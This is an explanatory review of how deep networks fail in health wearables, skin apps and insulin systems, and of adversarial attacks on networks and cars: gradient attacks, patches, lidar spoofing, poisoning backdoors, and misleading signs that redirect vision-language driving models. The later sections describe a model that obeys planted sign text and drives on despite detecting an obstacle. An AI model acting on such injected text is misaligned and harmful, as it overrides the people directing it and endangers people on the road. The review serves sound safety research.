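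Skin tone could matter because melanin absorbs some of the light the sensor relies on. *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* criticises the Fitbit Heart Study for checking that its results held across age groups without doing the same for racial groups. Bent and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of skin tone on heart-rate accuracy. Their sample was small, and measuring an average heart rate is easier than judging the rhythm, so the result doesn't rule out a problem with atrial fibrillation alerts.

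### High blood pressure

Apple's hypertension alert, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in September 2025, uses a deep network. According to Apple (2025), the watch records 60 seconds of the signal from its optical sensor about every two hours while the wearer sits still. A deep network, trained on a large set of unlabelled recordings, reduces each recording to a set of features. Simpler linear models, trained with readings from blood pressure cuffs, turn the features into a risk score. The watch averages the scores over 30 days and notifies the wearer if the average exceeds a threshold.

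Apple tested its hypertension alert on 2,229 adults without a diagnosis of hypertension, who also measured their blood pressure with a cuff twice a day. Among the 1,863 with usable data, sensitivity was 41.2% and specificity 92.3%. Apple had set the threshold to limit false alerts. Of the 99 people who got a false alert, 53 had blood pressure that was above normal but short of hypertension.

After adjusting for age, weight and other differences, Apple found no clinically meaningful difference in accuracy by race, sex or skin tone among participants with usable data. Based on Apple's percentages, about 337 participants had one of the two darkest skin types, and about 227 of them were included in the analysis. Roughly a third were not included, compared with about 14% of everyone else. The reasons could include weak optical signals, missing cuff readings or breaches of the study's rules, but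 Apple doesn't break them down by group. If weak signals were the main reason, the feature would work less often for people with dark skin, even though it was equally accurate when it did work.

Researchers at the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania then estimated how an alert changes the probability of hypertension for Americans of different ages. The University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?* reports that an alert raises the probability from 14% to 47% for adults under 30, and from 45% to 81% for those aged 60 or over. An older person who gets no alert still has a 34% chance of having hypertension.

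Putting Apple's overall sensitivity and specificity into the formula above, with a different p for each group, gives almost exactly these results. In Apple's data, sensitivity is higher and specificity lower in older people, so the true figures for each age will be somewhat different. The chance that an alert in an older person is correct is probably a little below 81%.

Missed cases seem a greater worry than false alerts for Apple's hypertension notifications. A false alert causes some anxiety and leads to a few cuff measurements. A missed case leaves the wearer no worse off than without a watch, unless they assume that no alert means normal blood pressure and skip a check they would otherwise have had. Apple tells users during setup that not everyone with hypertension will get a notification, but nobody has yet shown how many users understand this.

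### Photographs of skin

Skin apps typically analyse phone photographs with a convolutional network, a deep network that detects local patterns such as edges and patches of colour. Researchers have mostly tested these apps on well-lit, sharply focused images taken through a special magnifying lens. People at home use whatever lighting and phone they have. *From ABCD to AI* reports that apps with a claimed sensitivity of 95% often struggle to reach 80% when ordinary people use them.

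SkinVision, an app with European certification, did worse than that in one large study. *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* reports that the app rated 27 times as many of the study's 1,204 pigmented lesions "high risk" as dermatologists did. Sensitivity ranged from 41% to 83%, and specificity from 60% to 83%.

Some over-flagging is reasonable. If missing a melanoma is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, an app should flag any lesion with more than about a 2% chance (1 in 51) of being one. But an app that flags so many lesions should miss few melanomas, and SkinVision's sensitivity range starts at 41%, which suggests that it missed melanomas as well as over-flagging harmless lesions. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* cites other studies in which apps rated nearly 30% of melanomas low risk. Unlike watch users, these people were already worried enough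 to take a photograph, and a low-risk rating may lead them to wait while the cancer spreads.

The effect of skin tone is clearer in dermatology than for pulse sensors. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou and colleagues tested three networks on 656 images with confirmed diagnoses. All three did much worse than on their original tests, particularly on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Further training on some of the new images closed the gap between light and dark skin, so the gap came at least partly from the training data rather than from a limit of photography.

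Developers in Brazil tested an app for leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that causes skin sores, at several centres in the Amazon. Its sensitivity of 92% matched the results from development, but its specificity was only 42%. *Feasibility study of an AI-powered mobile app to support cutaneous leishmaniasis diagnosis* calls this the "ideal-world" analysis because it excluded diseases absent from the training data. The app was right in 104 of 137 cases (76%), but 92 of the patients had leishmaniasis, so giving everyone that diagnosis would have been right 67% of the time. The app also labelled about a third of the skin cancers as leishmaniasis, so in a clinic that relied on it, those patients might have got a drug for parasites instead of a biopsy.

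### Glucose forecasts and insulin doses

Most commercial insulin systems use classical control. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a trial of one such system in 36 adults with type 1 diabetes, comparing it with an ordinary pump and glucose sensor over 12 days each. The automated system raised the time that glucose spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL from 61% to 69%, and cut the time below 70 from 3.5% to 1.6%. It was operational 90.2% of the time, so the average user went without automation for about 28 hours over the 12 days, a failure of availability that is unrelated to the quality of the dosing algorithm.

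Deep networks are more common in research on glucose forecasting. A forecaster takes the last hour or two of sensor readings, often with meals and insulin doses, and predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. Researchers often test forecasters on OhioT1DM, a public data set with eight weeks of records from each of twelve people. The best entry in a 2020 contest had a typical error of about 18 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 32 mg/dL at 60 minutes. With an error of 18, glucose could still fall below 70, where low blood sugar begins, when the forecast is 85. The contest tested forecasters on later days from the same people they had trained on, which is easier than forecasting for someone new.

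A network that forecasts glucose accurately can still be unsuitable for choosing insulin doses. In recorded data, large doses usually accompany large meals, so a network may learn that glucose tends to rise after a large dose. This does little harm if the network is only used for forecasting. But if a controller uses it to compare possible doses, the network could wrongly predict that more insulin will raise glucose. Classical controllers avoid this error because their equations specify that insulin lowers glucose. They still have to handle illness and exercise, which change how strongly a dose works.

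Missed meals and false detections both matter in a closed-loop insulin system. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, added a network that detects meals from glucose data and doses for them. It detected 83.3% of meals, on average 25.9 minutes after they began. About one in six detections was false and could lead to insulin for a meal the user hadn't eaten. In the four hours after meals, the system did not significantly reduce the total rise in glucose compared with a classical controller.

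Pryor and colleagues' miniature network, which imitates a conventional controller, worked without meal announcements. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that, in a pilot with six adults, it kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 67.7% of the time and below 70 for 1.6%. Average glucose was 161 mg/dL, compared with 168 on the participants' usual commercial systems. These results are encouraging, but a trial of six people for a week each is far too small to reveal a dangerous error that happens once a year.

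### When the sensor is wrong

A dosing algorithm can work correctly and still harm the user if the sensor reading is wrong. For example, sleeping on a glucose sensor can squeeze the tissue around it and produce a falsely low reading. The pump then withholds insulin that the person needs.

In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give false low readings for long periods. It traced the fault to one production line and estimated that about three million sensors in the United States were affected. Abbott had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide possibly linked to the fault. People who trust a false low reading may eat sugar they don't need or skip insulin. Because the fault was in the hardware, retraining a forecasting network would not have removed it. Software that compared the readings with recent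 doses and meals might have flagged some of the false ones.

New hardware can also change the data an algorithm receives, even if the algorithm stays the same. In a March 2025 warning letter, the FDA objected that Dexcom had changed a material in its glucose sensors and that the altered sensors were less accurate than the originals. An algorithm validated on the old sensors would then receive less accurate readings than those it was tested on.

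Other recalls involved faults outside the sensor and the dosing algorithm. In 2024 Tandem corrected a phone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the battery of the connected insulin pump. Tandem had reports of 224 injuries. In 2025 Dexcom recalled handheld receivers with faulty loudspeakers. Someone asleep next to the receiver might not hear an alarm for dangerously low glucose, even if the sensor and software worked correctly.

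## How can a small change to an input mislead a network?

The failures of cars and health devices so far were accidents. A network can also fail because someone deliberately altered its input, and the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

Let δ be the change, a list of numbers with one entry for each pixel or reading. The attacker may choose any δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε, where ε is small enough that a person would still give the input the same label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

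max L(f(x + δ), y), over all allowed δ

Here L is the training loss, which rises smoothly as the output moves away from the correct label. Developers train the network by adjusting its weights to make L small on a fixed set of examples. An attacker instead leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the input to make L large.

### One step or many

The backward pass from training can also show how the loss responds to each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

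δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The symbol ∇ₓL stands for the list of the loss's responses to small changes in each pixel, and "sign" replaces each response with +1 or −1. Every pixel therefore changes by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, one network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits. For one photograph, changing the pixels by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record changed a larger network's answer.

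Projected gradient descent repeats the step with a smaller size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))]

If a pixel has changed by more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were nearly the same every time. They conjecture that no other attack based on gradients will do much better. The attack has become a standard test, but a network that resists it may still have adversarial examples that it didn't find.

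### A thousand small changes

Small changes to an input can mislead a network because their effects can add up. Suppose a single unit adds up 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and outputs "pedestrian" if the total is above zero. For one picture, the total is 0.6. An attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by only 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0. The total is now −0.4, so the unit no longer outputs "pedestrian", although no single input changed noticeably.

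Random noise of the same size does far less, because most of the shifts cancel. The typical total shift is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. With n inputs, the worst-case change has √n times the effect of a random one, so the gap widens as n grows.

By this reasoning, small changes to a camera image with millions of numbers can shift a unit much further than small changes to a glucose record. Two hours of glucose readings at five-minute intervals make 24 inputs, and the same unit would shift by only 0.024. An attacker would probably have to change each reading by more, though a network with few inputs may also have larger weights.

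### Competing explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave much like this single unit because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easy to train. The one-step attack treats the network as if it were linear, so its success supports their argument. An experiment with a fully linear classifier that told 3s from 7s also supports it. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack, so the problem does not require depth. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significant non-linear behaviour even within small changes, and more of it in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The strict linear explanation is therefore wrong for the networks in that test.

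Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the training data instead. Training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint patterns that people don't see and that a small change can reverse. To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, altered each picture just enough for a standard network to put it in a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", and to a person the whole new set looked mislabelled.

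A new network that learned only from this set got 63.3% of unaltered test pictures right, where guessing would get 10%. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained something that helps to identify cats. In a harder version, every class always received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently indicated the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right.

This explanation also accounts for why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled pictures, and the types that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

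But fragile patterns don't explain every case. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial examples on four more copies of the attacked network, which differed only in their random starting weights. Many examples with very small changes had little effect on the copies, so they seem to exploit flaws specific to the attacked network's weights. Larger changes mostly used patterns that the copies shared.

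Crawford and colleagues also made adversarial examples designed not to transfer to other networks, then cropped, flipped, slightly rotated or recoloured them. About 86% went back to the correct label, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label about 95% of the time. A moving camera constantly crops and tilts its view, so an attack that depends on one particular set of weights is unlikely to keep working for long on a road.

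The geometry of high-dimensional inputs offers a further explanation. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a deliberate search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. That is much closer than the nearest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere, which were 1.25 apart.

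They also proved a limit for this task that applies to any classifier. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. In 50,000 dimensions it gives 0.01.

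Photographs are not spread evenly over spheres, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same pictures to four resolutions and trained 192 networks on them. Attacks became easier as resolution rose. For one network that classified seeds, the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90% of pictures fell about tenfold from 64 by 64 pixels to 400 by 400. More inputs do seem to help the attacker, but the best-known proofs of inevitability don't explain why, because the pictures in each class occupied too tiny a part of the space for those proofs to apply.

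Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, altered random noise until a network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a given class. For a standard network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural pictures of one class vary in about 20. If nearly every direction contains something the network would label "cat", a picture of a dog is never far from such an image. Across 18 networks, the images assigned to a class varied in fewer dimensions for networks that resisted attacks better. This is a correlation, so the lower dimension could be either a cause or a result of the resistance.

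These explanations may all be partly right. The relabelling experiment is the most persuasive piece of evidence, because it tested a surprising prediction that could easily have failed, and because geometry alone wouldn't lead us to expect that a network could learn from such labels.

### What the attacker knows

The gradient formulas need the network's weights, so they describe white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the network and see its outputs. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) distinguishes attacks that use the network's confidence scores from those that use only its final decision. The second kind needs a very large number of queries.

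A transfer attack avoids most queries to the target, because the attacker prepares the example on a different network. Keeping the weights secret gives a manufacturer only limited protection, since an attacker can train a substitute that imitates the product's answers and run a white-box attack on it. Transfer attacks are less reliable than white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, and it classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks.

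Most attacks compute a new δ for each input. A universal attack uses a single δ that works on many inputs, which suits an attacker who can't know in advance what the camera will see. Houben and colleagues consider this a real threat because universal changes transfer well between networks.

Attackers may also want one particular wrong answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that this takes only a slightly larger change than causing any error, and that the difference shrinks as resolution rises. Some of a car's errors are much more severe than others, so an attack success rate that counts every wrong label, and is measured on the network alone, is a poor measure of the danger to people in the street.

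### Leaving the computer

In most of these experiments, the attacker edits the exact numbers that enter the network. An attacker at the roadside can't do that. A printed pattern has to work even though printers can't reproduce every colour. It also has to work from changing distances and angles, in varying light and weather, and despite noise from the camera.

The system may also process the image before the network receives it. Khalid and colleagues put a simple smoothing filter in front of a network, and it greatly weakened all the attacks they tried, but heavier smoothing removed details the network needed. The filter isn't a dependable defence, since an attacker who knows about it can account for it when calculating how to change the image.

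Physical attacks usually give up on being invisible. The attacker changes a small area as much as necessary, which produces a conspicuous patch, and looks for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

max average of L(f(t(x + δ)), y)

The average is over random transformations t, such as changes in distance, angle and brightness. Houben and colleagues describe patches that fool a classifier while covering no more than 2% of an image. Detectors, which must locate objects as well as classify them, are harder to fool, but in one experiment a patch suppressed every detection in an image without touching any of the objects. Other researchers have put stickers on traffic signs.

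### False signals and poisoned data

With an adversarial patch, the camera records the patch accurately, but the network misinterprets it. In sensor spoofing, the attacker makes the sensor record something false. For example, an attacker who sends false laser pulses to a lidar can make it detect an obstacle on an empty road. A network that reports this obstacle has interpreted its data correctly, so retraining it would not help, just as it would not have helped with Abbott's faulty glucose sensors. A second sensor of a different type is more likely to reveal the false reading.

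In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the network before its release, and can leave a backdoor that makes the network fail only when a certain trigger appears. Ordinary test data don't contain the trigger, so the network passes its tests. Khalid and colleagues also describe attacks on the hardware, in which voltage changes or electromagnetic interference corrupt the stored weights or the calculation. These attacks require access to the device, which is easier to get when sensors and computers are in public places or on people's wrists.

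### Is this a safety problem?

Houben and colleagues write that resistance to adversarial examples "might be more of a security issue than a safety issue", while resistance to corruptions such as fog is highly relevant to safety. One reason for this division is the difference in intent. The two are also measured differently: *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) defines corruption robustness by average performance and adversarial robustness by the worst case. Resisting one may not help a network resist the other. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise, the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, hardly fewer than networks trained without the noise.

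Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make the case against it. For a linear classifier, the distance d from an image to its nearest error follows from the error rate μ in random noise:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the strength of the noise on each pixel value. Suppose that σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of noisy versions of a CIFAR-10 picture wrong. A typical noisy version lies 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, from the original. The nearest error is only 0.23 away. Ford and colleagues tested several deep networks and found most of their errors at roughly the distance this formula predicts. On that evidence, a nearby adversarial example and an occasional mistake in noise belong to the same region of errors, and the second needs no attacker.

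Ford and colleagues also found that training with random noise moved the nearest error further away, which seems to contradict Goodfellow's result. The results may differ because Goodfellow's attacks moved each digit a total distance of up to 7, whereas Ford and colleagues searched only within a distance of 1.

Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, want carmakers to treat adversarial examples as part of the "safety of the intended functionality", the branch of vehicle safety that deals with hazards arising when nothing has broken. They suggest using universal changes as test cases that imitate bad weather and failing sensors. It is doubtful that this would work well, because Ford's formula concerns random noise, and fog and glare alter an image in more organised ways. Still, a carmaker that leaves adversarial testing entirely to its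 security team could miss a weakness that ordinary camera noise will eventually trigger.

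## Do these attacks work on real cars?

*Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (Schneier, 2017) describes the attack that made this question famous, in which Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and a network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. SC Magazine's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* gives success rates of 100% for stickers that looked like street art and two-thirds for stickers that looked like graffiti. Despite that headline, the researchers had fooled classifiers, which are networks that label pictures of signs, and no car had acted on the wrong label.

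An article in the AI Incident Database pointed out that a car might be harder to fool because its network gets many images of a sign, from different distances and angles, as the car approaches. Researchers took several more years to test how much this matters in cars on sale.

### Thirty tests on four models of car

For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. The cars use a camera to recognise signs and display them on the dashboard. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which model was which.

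They tried three published attacks that hide a sign from a network: RP2 (2018, from Eykholt's group), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the published ones, or better, on the original networks. The manufacturers keep their networks secret, so the team used transfer attacks, preparing each one separately on two public sign detectors.

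One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only 25 mph speed limit signs, and one recognised both. That made five functions to attack. The team tried six versions of the attack on each function, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in afternoon sun. With unaltered signs, every car displayed the right sign every time.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. The earlier rates were poor predictors of success on real cars. FTE had the highest rate, at 89.8%, but never hid a sign from any of the four cars. RP2 transferred between networks only 18.9% of the time, yet one version of it worked every time on one car.

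With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing every run, so some of the 28 may be unreliable rather than useless. The low speed probably made the sign harder to hide, because it stayed in each car's view for longer. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, since it counts all the sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

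### Why a hidden sign has to stay hidden

In three of the four models, the software kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, took it away for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. The software still treated the sign as if it were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

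With this memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants to create a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose that an attack works with probability 0.9 at each of ten independent moments:

hidden throughout: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

false sign detected at least once: 1 − 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 100%

Even a false sign that works with probability 0.1 at each moment would succeed about 65% of the time.

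The moments are not independent, because successive images show the sign in the same light and from nearly the same angle. If the result were the same at all ten moments, both kinds of attack would succeed 90% of the time. The true rate should therefore lie between 35% and 90% for hiding a sign, and between 90% and 100% for a false sign.

Wang and colleagues' own metrics let the success rate vary with distance. They divide the approach to the sign into n stretches, and write fᵢ for the share of images in stretch i on which the attack works:

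SysHA = Π fᵢ^(d/nvt), for hiding attacks

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d/nvt), for appearing attacks (false signs)

The number of separate moments, m, is d/(vt), where d is the distance from which the network normally detects the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is how long a detection must last for the memory to keep it. A car that travels at 10 metres per second, detects the sign from 30 metres and needs 0.3 seconds to store it has ten such moments. If the attack works equally well at every distance, with success rate x, the formulas reduce to xᵐ for hiding a sign and 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ for creating a false one. These also assume independence. For x = 0.5 and m = 5, they give 3.1% and 96.9%.

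The team then applied the first formula to the white-box versions of the three hiding attacks, using printed stop signs outdoors and the networks each attack was designed for.

| Attack | Average success on the network | Estimated success on a system with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of images taken within 5 metres, but in only 3.1% of those taken from 15 to 20 metres away, so the car would have plenty of chances to store the sign. The formulas can also change which attack ranks higher. SIB's false-sign version worked on the network only about a third as often as its hiding version, but with sign memory, the false-sign version's estimated success is 87.6%, nearly twice that of the hiding version.

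Sign memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the cars. The one car model without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the model that two attacks fooled has it. The networks in the cars may have been too different from the public ones. Wang and colleagues call sign memory only a potential major factor.

### False signs on the dashboard

If the arithmetic is right, adding a false sign should work better against cars than hiding a real one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an image generator. Its attack, DiffSign, produces pictures that resemble logos or street art but are recognised by a network as a particular traffic sign.

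Researchers tested DiffSign on networks, in a simulator and on vehicles. On networks, printed versions succeeded 83.3% of the time across different distances, angles and lighting. The false stop sign's success rate was much lower at night, at 47.8%. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for the older attacks, because its network recognised them only at short range, too late to affect its driving.

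The vehicle test used cars from two leading brands. A driver drove each car past the pictures ten times per set-up while an observer watched the dashboard. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a nonexistent 5 km/h speed limit or "children crossing" sign. That is far above the 6.67% for hidden signs, as one would expect from the arithmetic, although the two studies used different cars and signs. Ma and colleagues counted what appeared on the display and did not test whether either car would brake.

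Of 121 people who looked at the DiffSign images, only 21% thought they contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. But only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life, so a passer-by might well find one odd without knowing what it was for.

### From a wrong output to a wrong turn

In a self-driving car, other software acts on the network's output and may correct its errors. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using three complete driving programs from a public competition in the CARLA simulator. The researchers placed printed-style patches in the simulated street, some meant to stop the car and others to steer it out of its lane. The attacker knew the weights of the vision network but could not alter the rest of the program.

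Some patches fooled the network but did not change how the car drove. Two of the programs compare the direction of the network's proposed path with that of the next GPS point on the route. If they differ too much, the program ignores the network and steers towards the GPS point. Controllers that convert the path into steering and throttle commands also blocked some attacks. Stopping attacks often also worked on other programs, while steering attacks needed more tailoring. This makes sense, since checking the car's direction does not protect against a needless stop.

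These programs date from 2021 and 2022, and as far as Wong and colleagues know, no real vehicle uses them. Their results show that a network's error rate under attack can greatly overstate the danger, but not how often it would do so in a commercial robotaxi.

Other simulator results are less reassuring. *AD²* (2026) studied attacks that corrupt the camera's signal, for example with sound or electromagnetic interference. In the CARLA simulator, corrupting only some of the images made recent end-to-end driving programs drive significantly worse.

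### Deceiving the sensors

Researchers have carried out some sensor attacks on real vehicles. In *MobilBye* (2019), a drone carrying a projector displayed traffic signs in view of a moving car with a commercial driver-assistance system from Mobileye. The attacker did not have to be nearby. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated black-and-white stripes can interfere with the algorithms and AI models that estimate an object's distance from camera images.

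Most of the vehicle tests target lidar, which researchers had until recently attacked only indoors or at walking pace. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that tracks an approaching car and fires laser pulses at its lidar from up to 110 metres away. They drove a lidar-equipped car along a private road towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack stopped the detector from reporting the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

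Some newer lidars mark their own pulses so they can reject others. Sato and colleagues designed a second attack against these lidars, and at 60 km/h it always hid the pedestrian beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, where the attack mattered most, it succeeded 50% of the time. But the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that range even without an attack, so the attack may have made no difference there.

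Driving software did not control the car in these high-speed tests, so the team also tested a small experimental vehicle that ran Autoware, an open-source driving program. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it drove into the mock car at 5 km/h. In another test, it travelled at up to 15 km/h and stopped for a wall that wasn't there. Autoware found obstacles in these tests by grouping nearby lidar points, a classical method, so the vehicle's vulnerability did not depend on a deep network.

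*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors instead of lasers to add objects to a lidar's view or remove them, in controlled physical experiments and in the CARLA simulator, and triggered hazardous driving behaviour in the Autoware driving software. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked localisation, in which a car works out its position by matching lidar data to a map. In tests on ground vehicles, it caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three popular algorithms that the researchers tried.

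A car with several kinds of sensor may detect that its lidar data is wrong. According to *SoK* (2025), which traces how sensor attacks affect the rest of the driving software, a hidden object leads to a collision only if the lidar outweighs the other sensors when the software combines their data and the attack keeps working as the car gets close. An attacker could also target two sensors together. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes projecting an infrared pattern for the camera and spoofing the lidar at the same place, so that both detect the same non-existent object.

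### Signs that give orders

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, networks that take in images and text and answer in words. Developers hope these models can reason about situations missing from their training data. But the models also read any text in the scene, which can include text written by an attacker.

*Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes an early case in which researchers stuck a handwritten label on an object, and CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classified the object as whatever the label said. It also cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text reduced accuracy by 26% on average. Both tests used pictures and involved no driving.

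In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs on DriveLM, a research driving system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about camera images before choosing an action. In one scene, pedestrians are crossing in front of the car, so it should brake. With GPT-4o as the model, adding the signs to the images produced the attacker's chosen action 81.8% of the time, and about as often on images that had not been used to design the signs. With InternVL, an open-weight model, the system chose the attacker's action 54.7% of the time, but it also did so 29.4% of the time without a sign.

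The attack works only with some signs. The model correctly stopped for the pedestrians when someone held up a sign that read "Go Onward", and again when the sign read "Proceed". But it drove on when the "Proceed" sign was in different colours.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot vehicle, with a second robot blocking its path. On images from the robot's camera, GPT-4o output the command to proceed 87.8% of the time when the sign was on the obstacle and 92.5% when it stood to one side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. These figures count commands, not collisions. In one case, the model's explanation included both the risk of a collision and the conclusion, based on the sign, that moving forward was safe. The model had detected the obstacle in that case, so better object detection would not have helped.

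Developers also can't solve the problem by making the model ignore text, because drivers have to obey some signs. The model has to judge which signs have authority over the car. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes tests on driving images in which a model obeyed a sign it should have ignored and ignored one it should have obeyed. It was told to drive ahead but turned right when a roadside billboard displayed "TURN RIGHT". In another scene, it was told to drive forward past a "Road Closed" sign, and it did.

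Text could also do harm by delaying a decision without changing it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies words in a scene that make a robot's model reason for longer. In a car, such a delay could make a correct decision to brake come too late.

The Drive's *Research shows how self-driving AI can be hijacked* describes text attacks as more alarming than altered signs. If someone hides a stop sign, the car can still detect crossing traffic and brake, but a misleading instruction can override the decision to brake even when the model has detected the danger. This difference is real, but it applies only to systems that let a language model's answer decide what the car does. The tests in *CHAI* used a research system and a small robot, so they don't measure the success rate on any car on sale.

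### A laboratory matter, or luck?

No one appears to have publicly documented the use of an adversarial sticker, a false sign of this kind or sensor spoofing to attack a car on a public road. Such an attack could be hard to recognise because it might look like an ordinary mistake.

The documented interference is much cruder. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver has been stopping Waymo cars by pulling in front of them, surrounding them with traffic cones and throwing eggs. He did this seven times in October 2026 alone, costing Waymo about $2,000 in total. The cars' networks interpreted the cones correctly. Waymo programs its cars not to enter areas marked by cones, and the man took advantage of that.

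People who want to cause trouble therefore have easier methods than an adversarial example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can take it down, which also works against human drivers. This supports the view that most of these attacks are confined to the laboratory. So do the 28 failures out of 30 and the GPS rules that overrode a misled network.

The opposite reading is that carmakers have been lucky in their architecture. Wang and colleagues' study provides evidence for both readings. They conclude that existing hiding attacks are unlikely to affect commercial systems in general. UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study stressed that cheap attacks can make signs undetectable to some vehicles, which is true, but this happened with only one function of one car.

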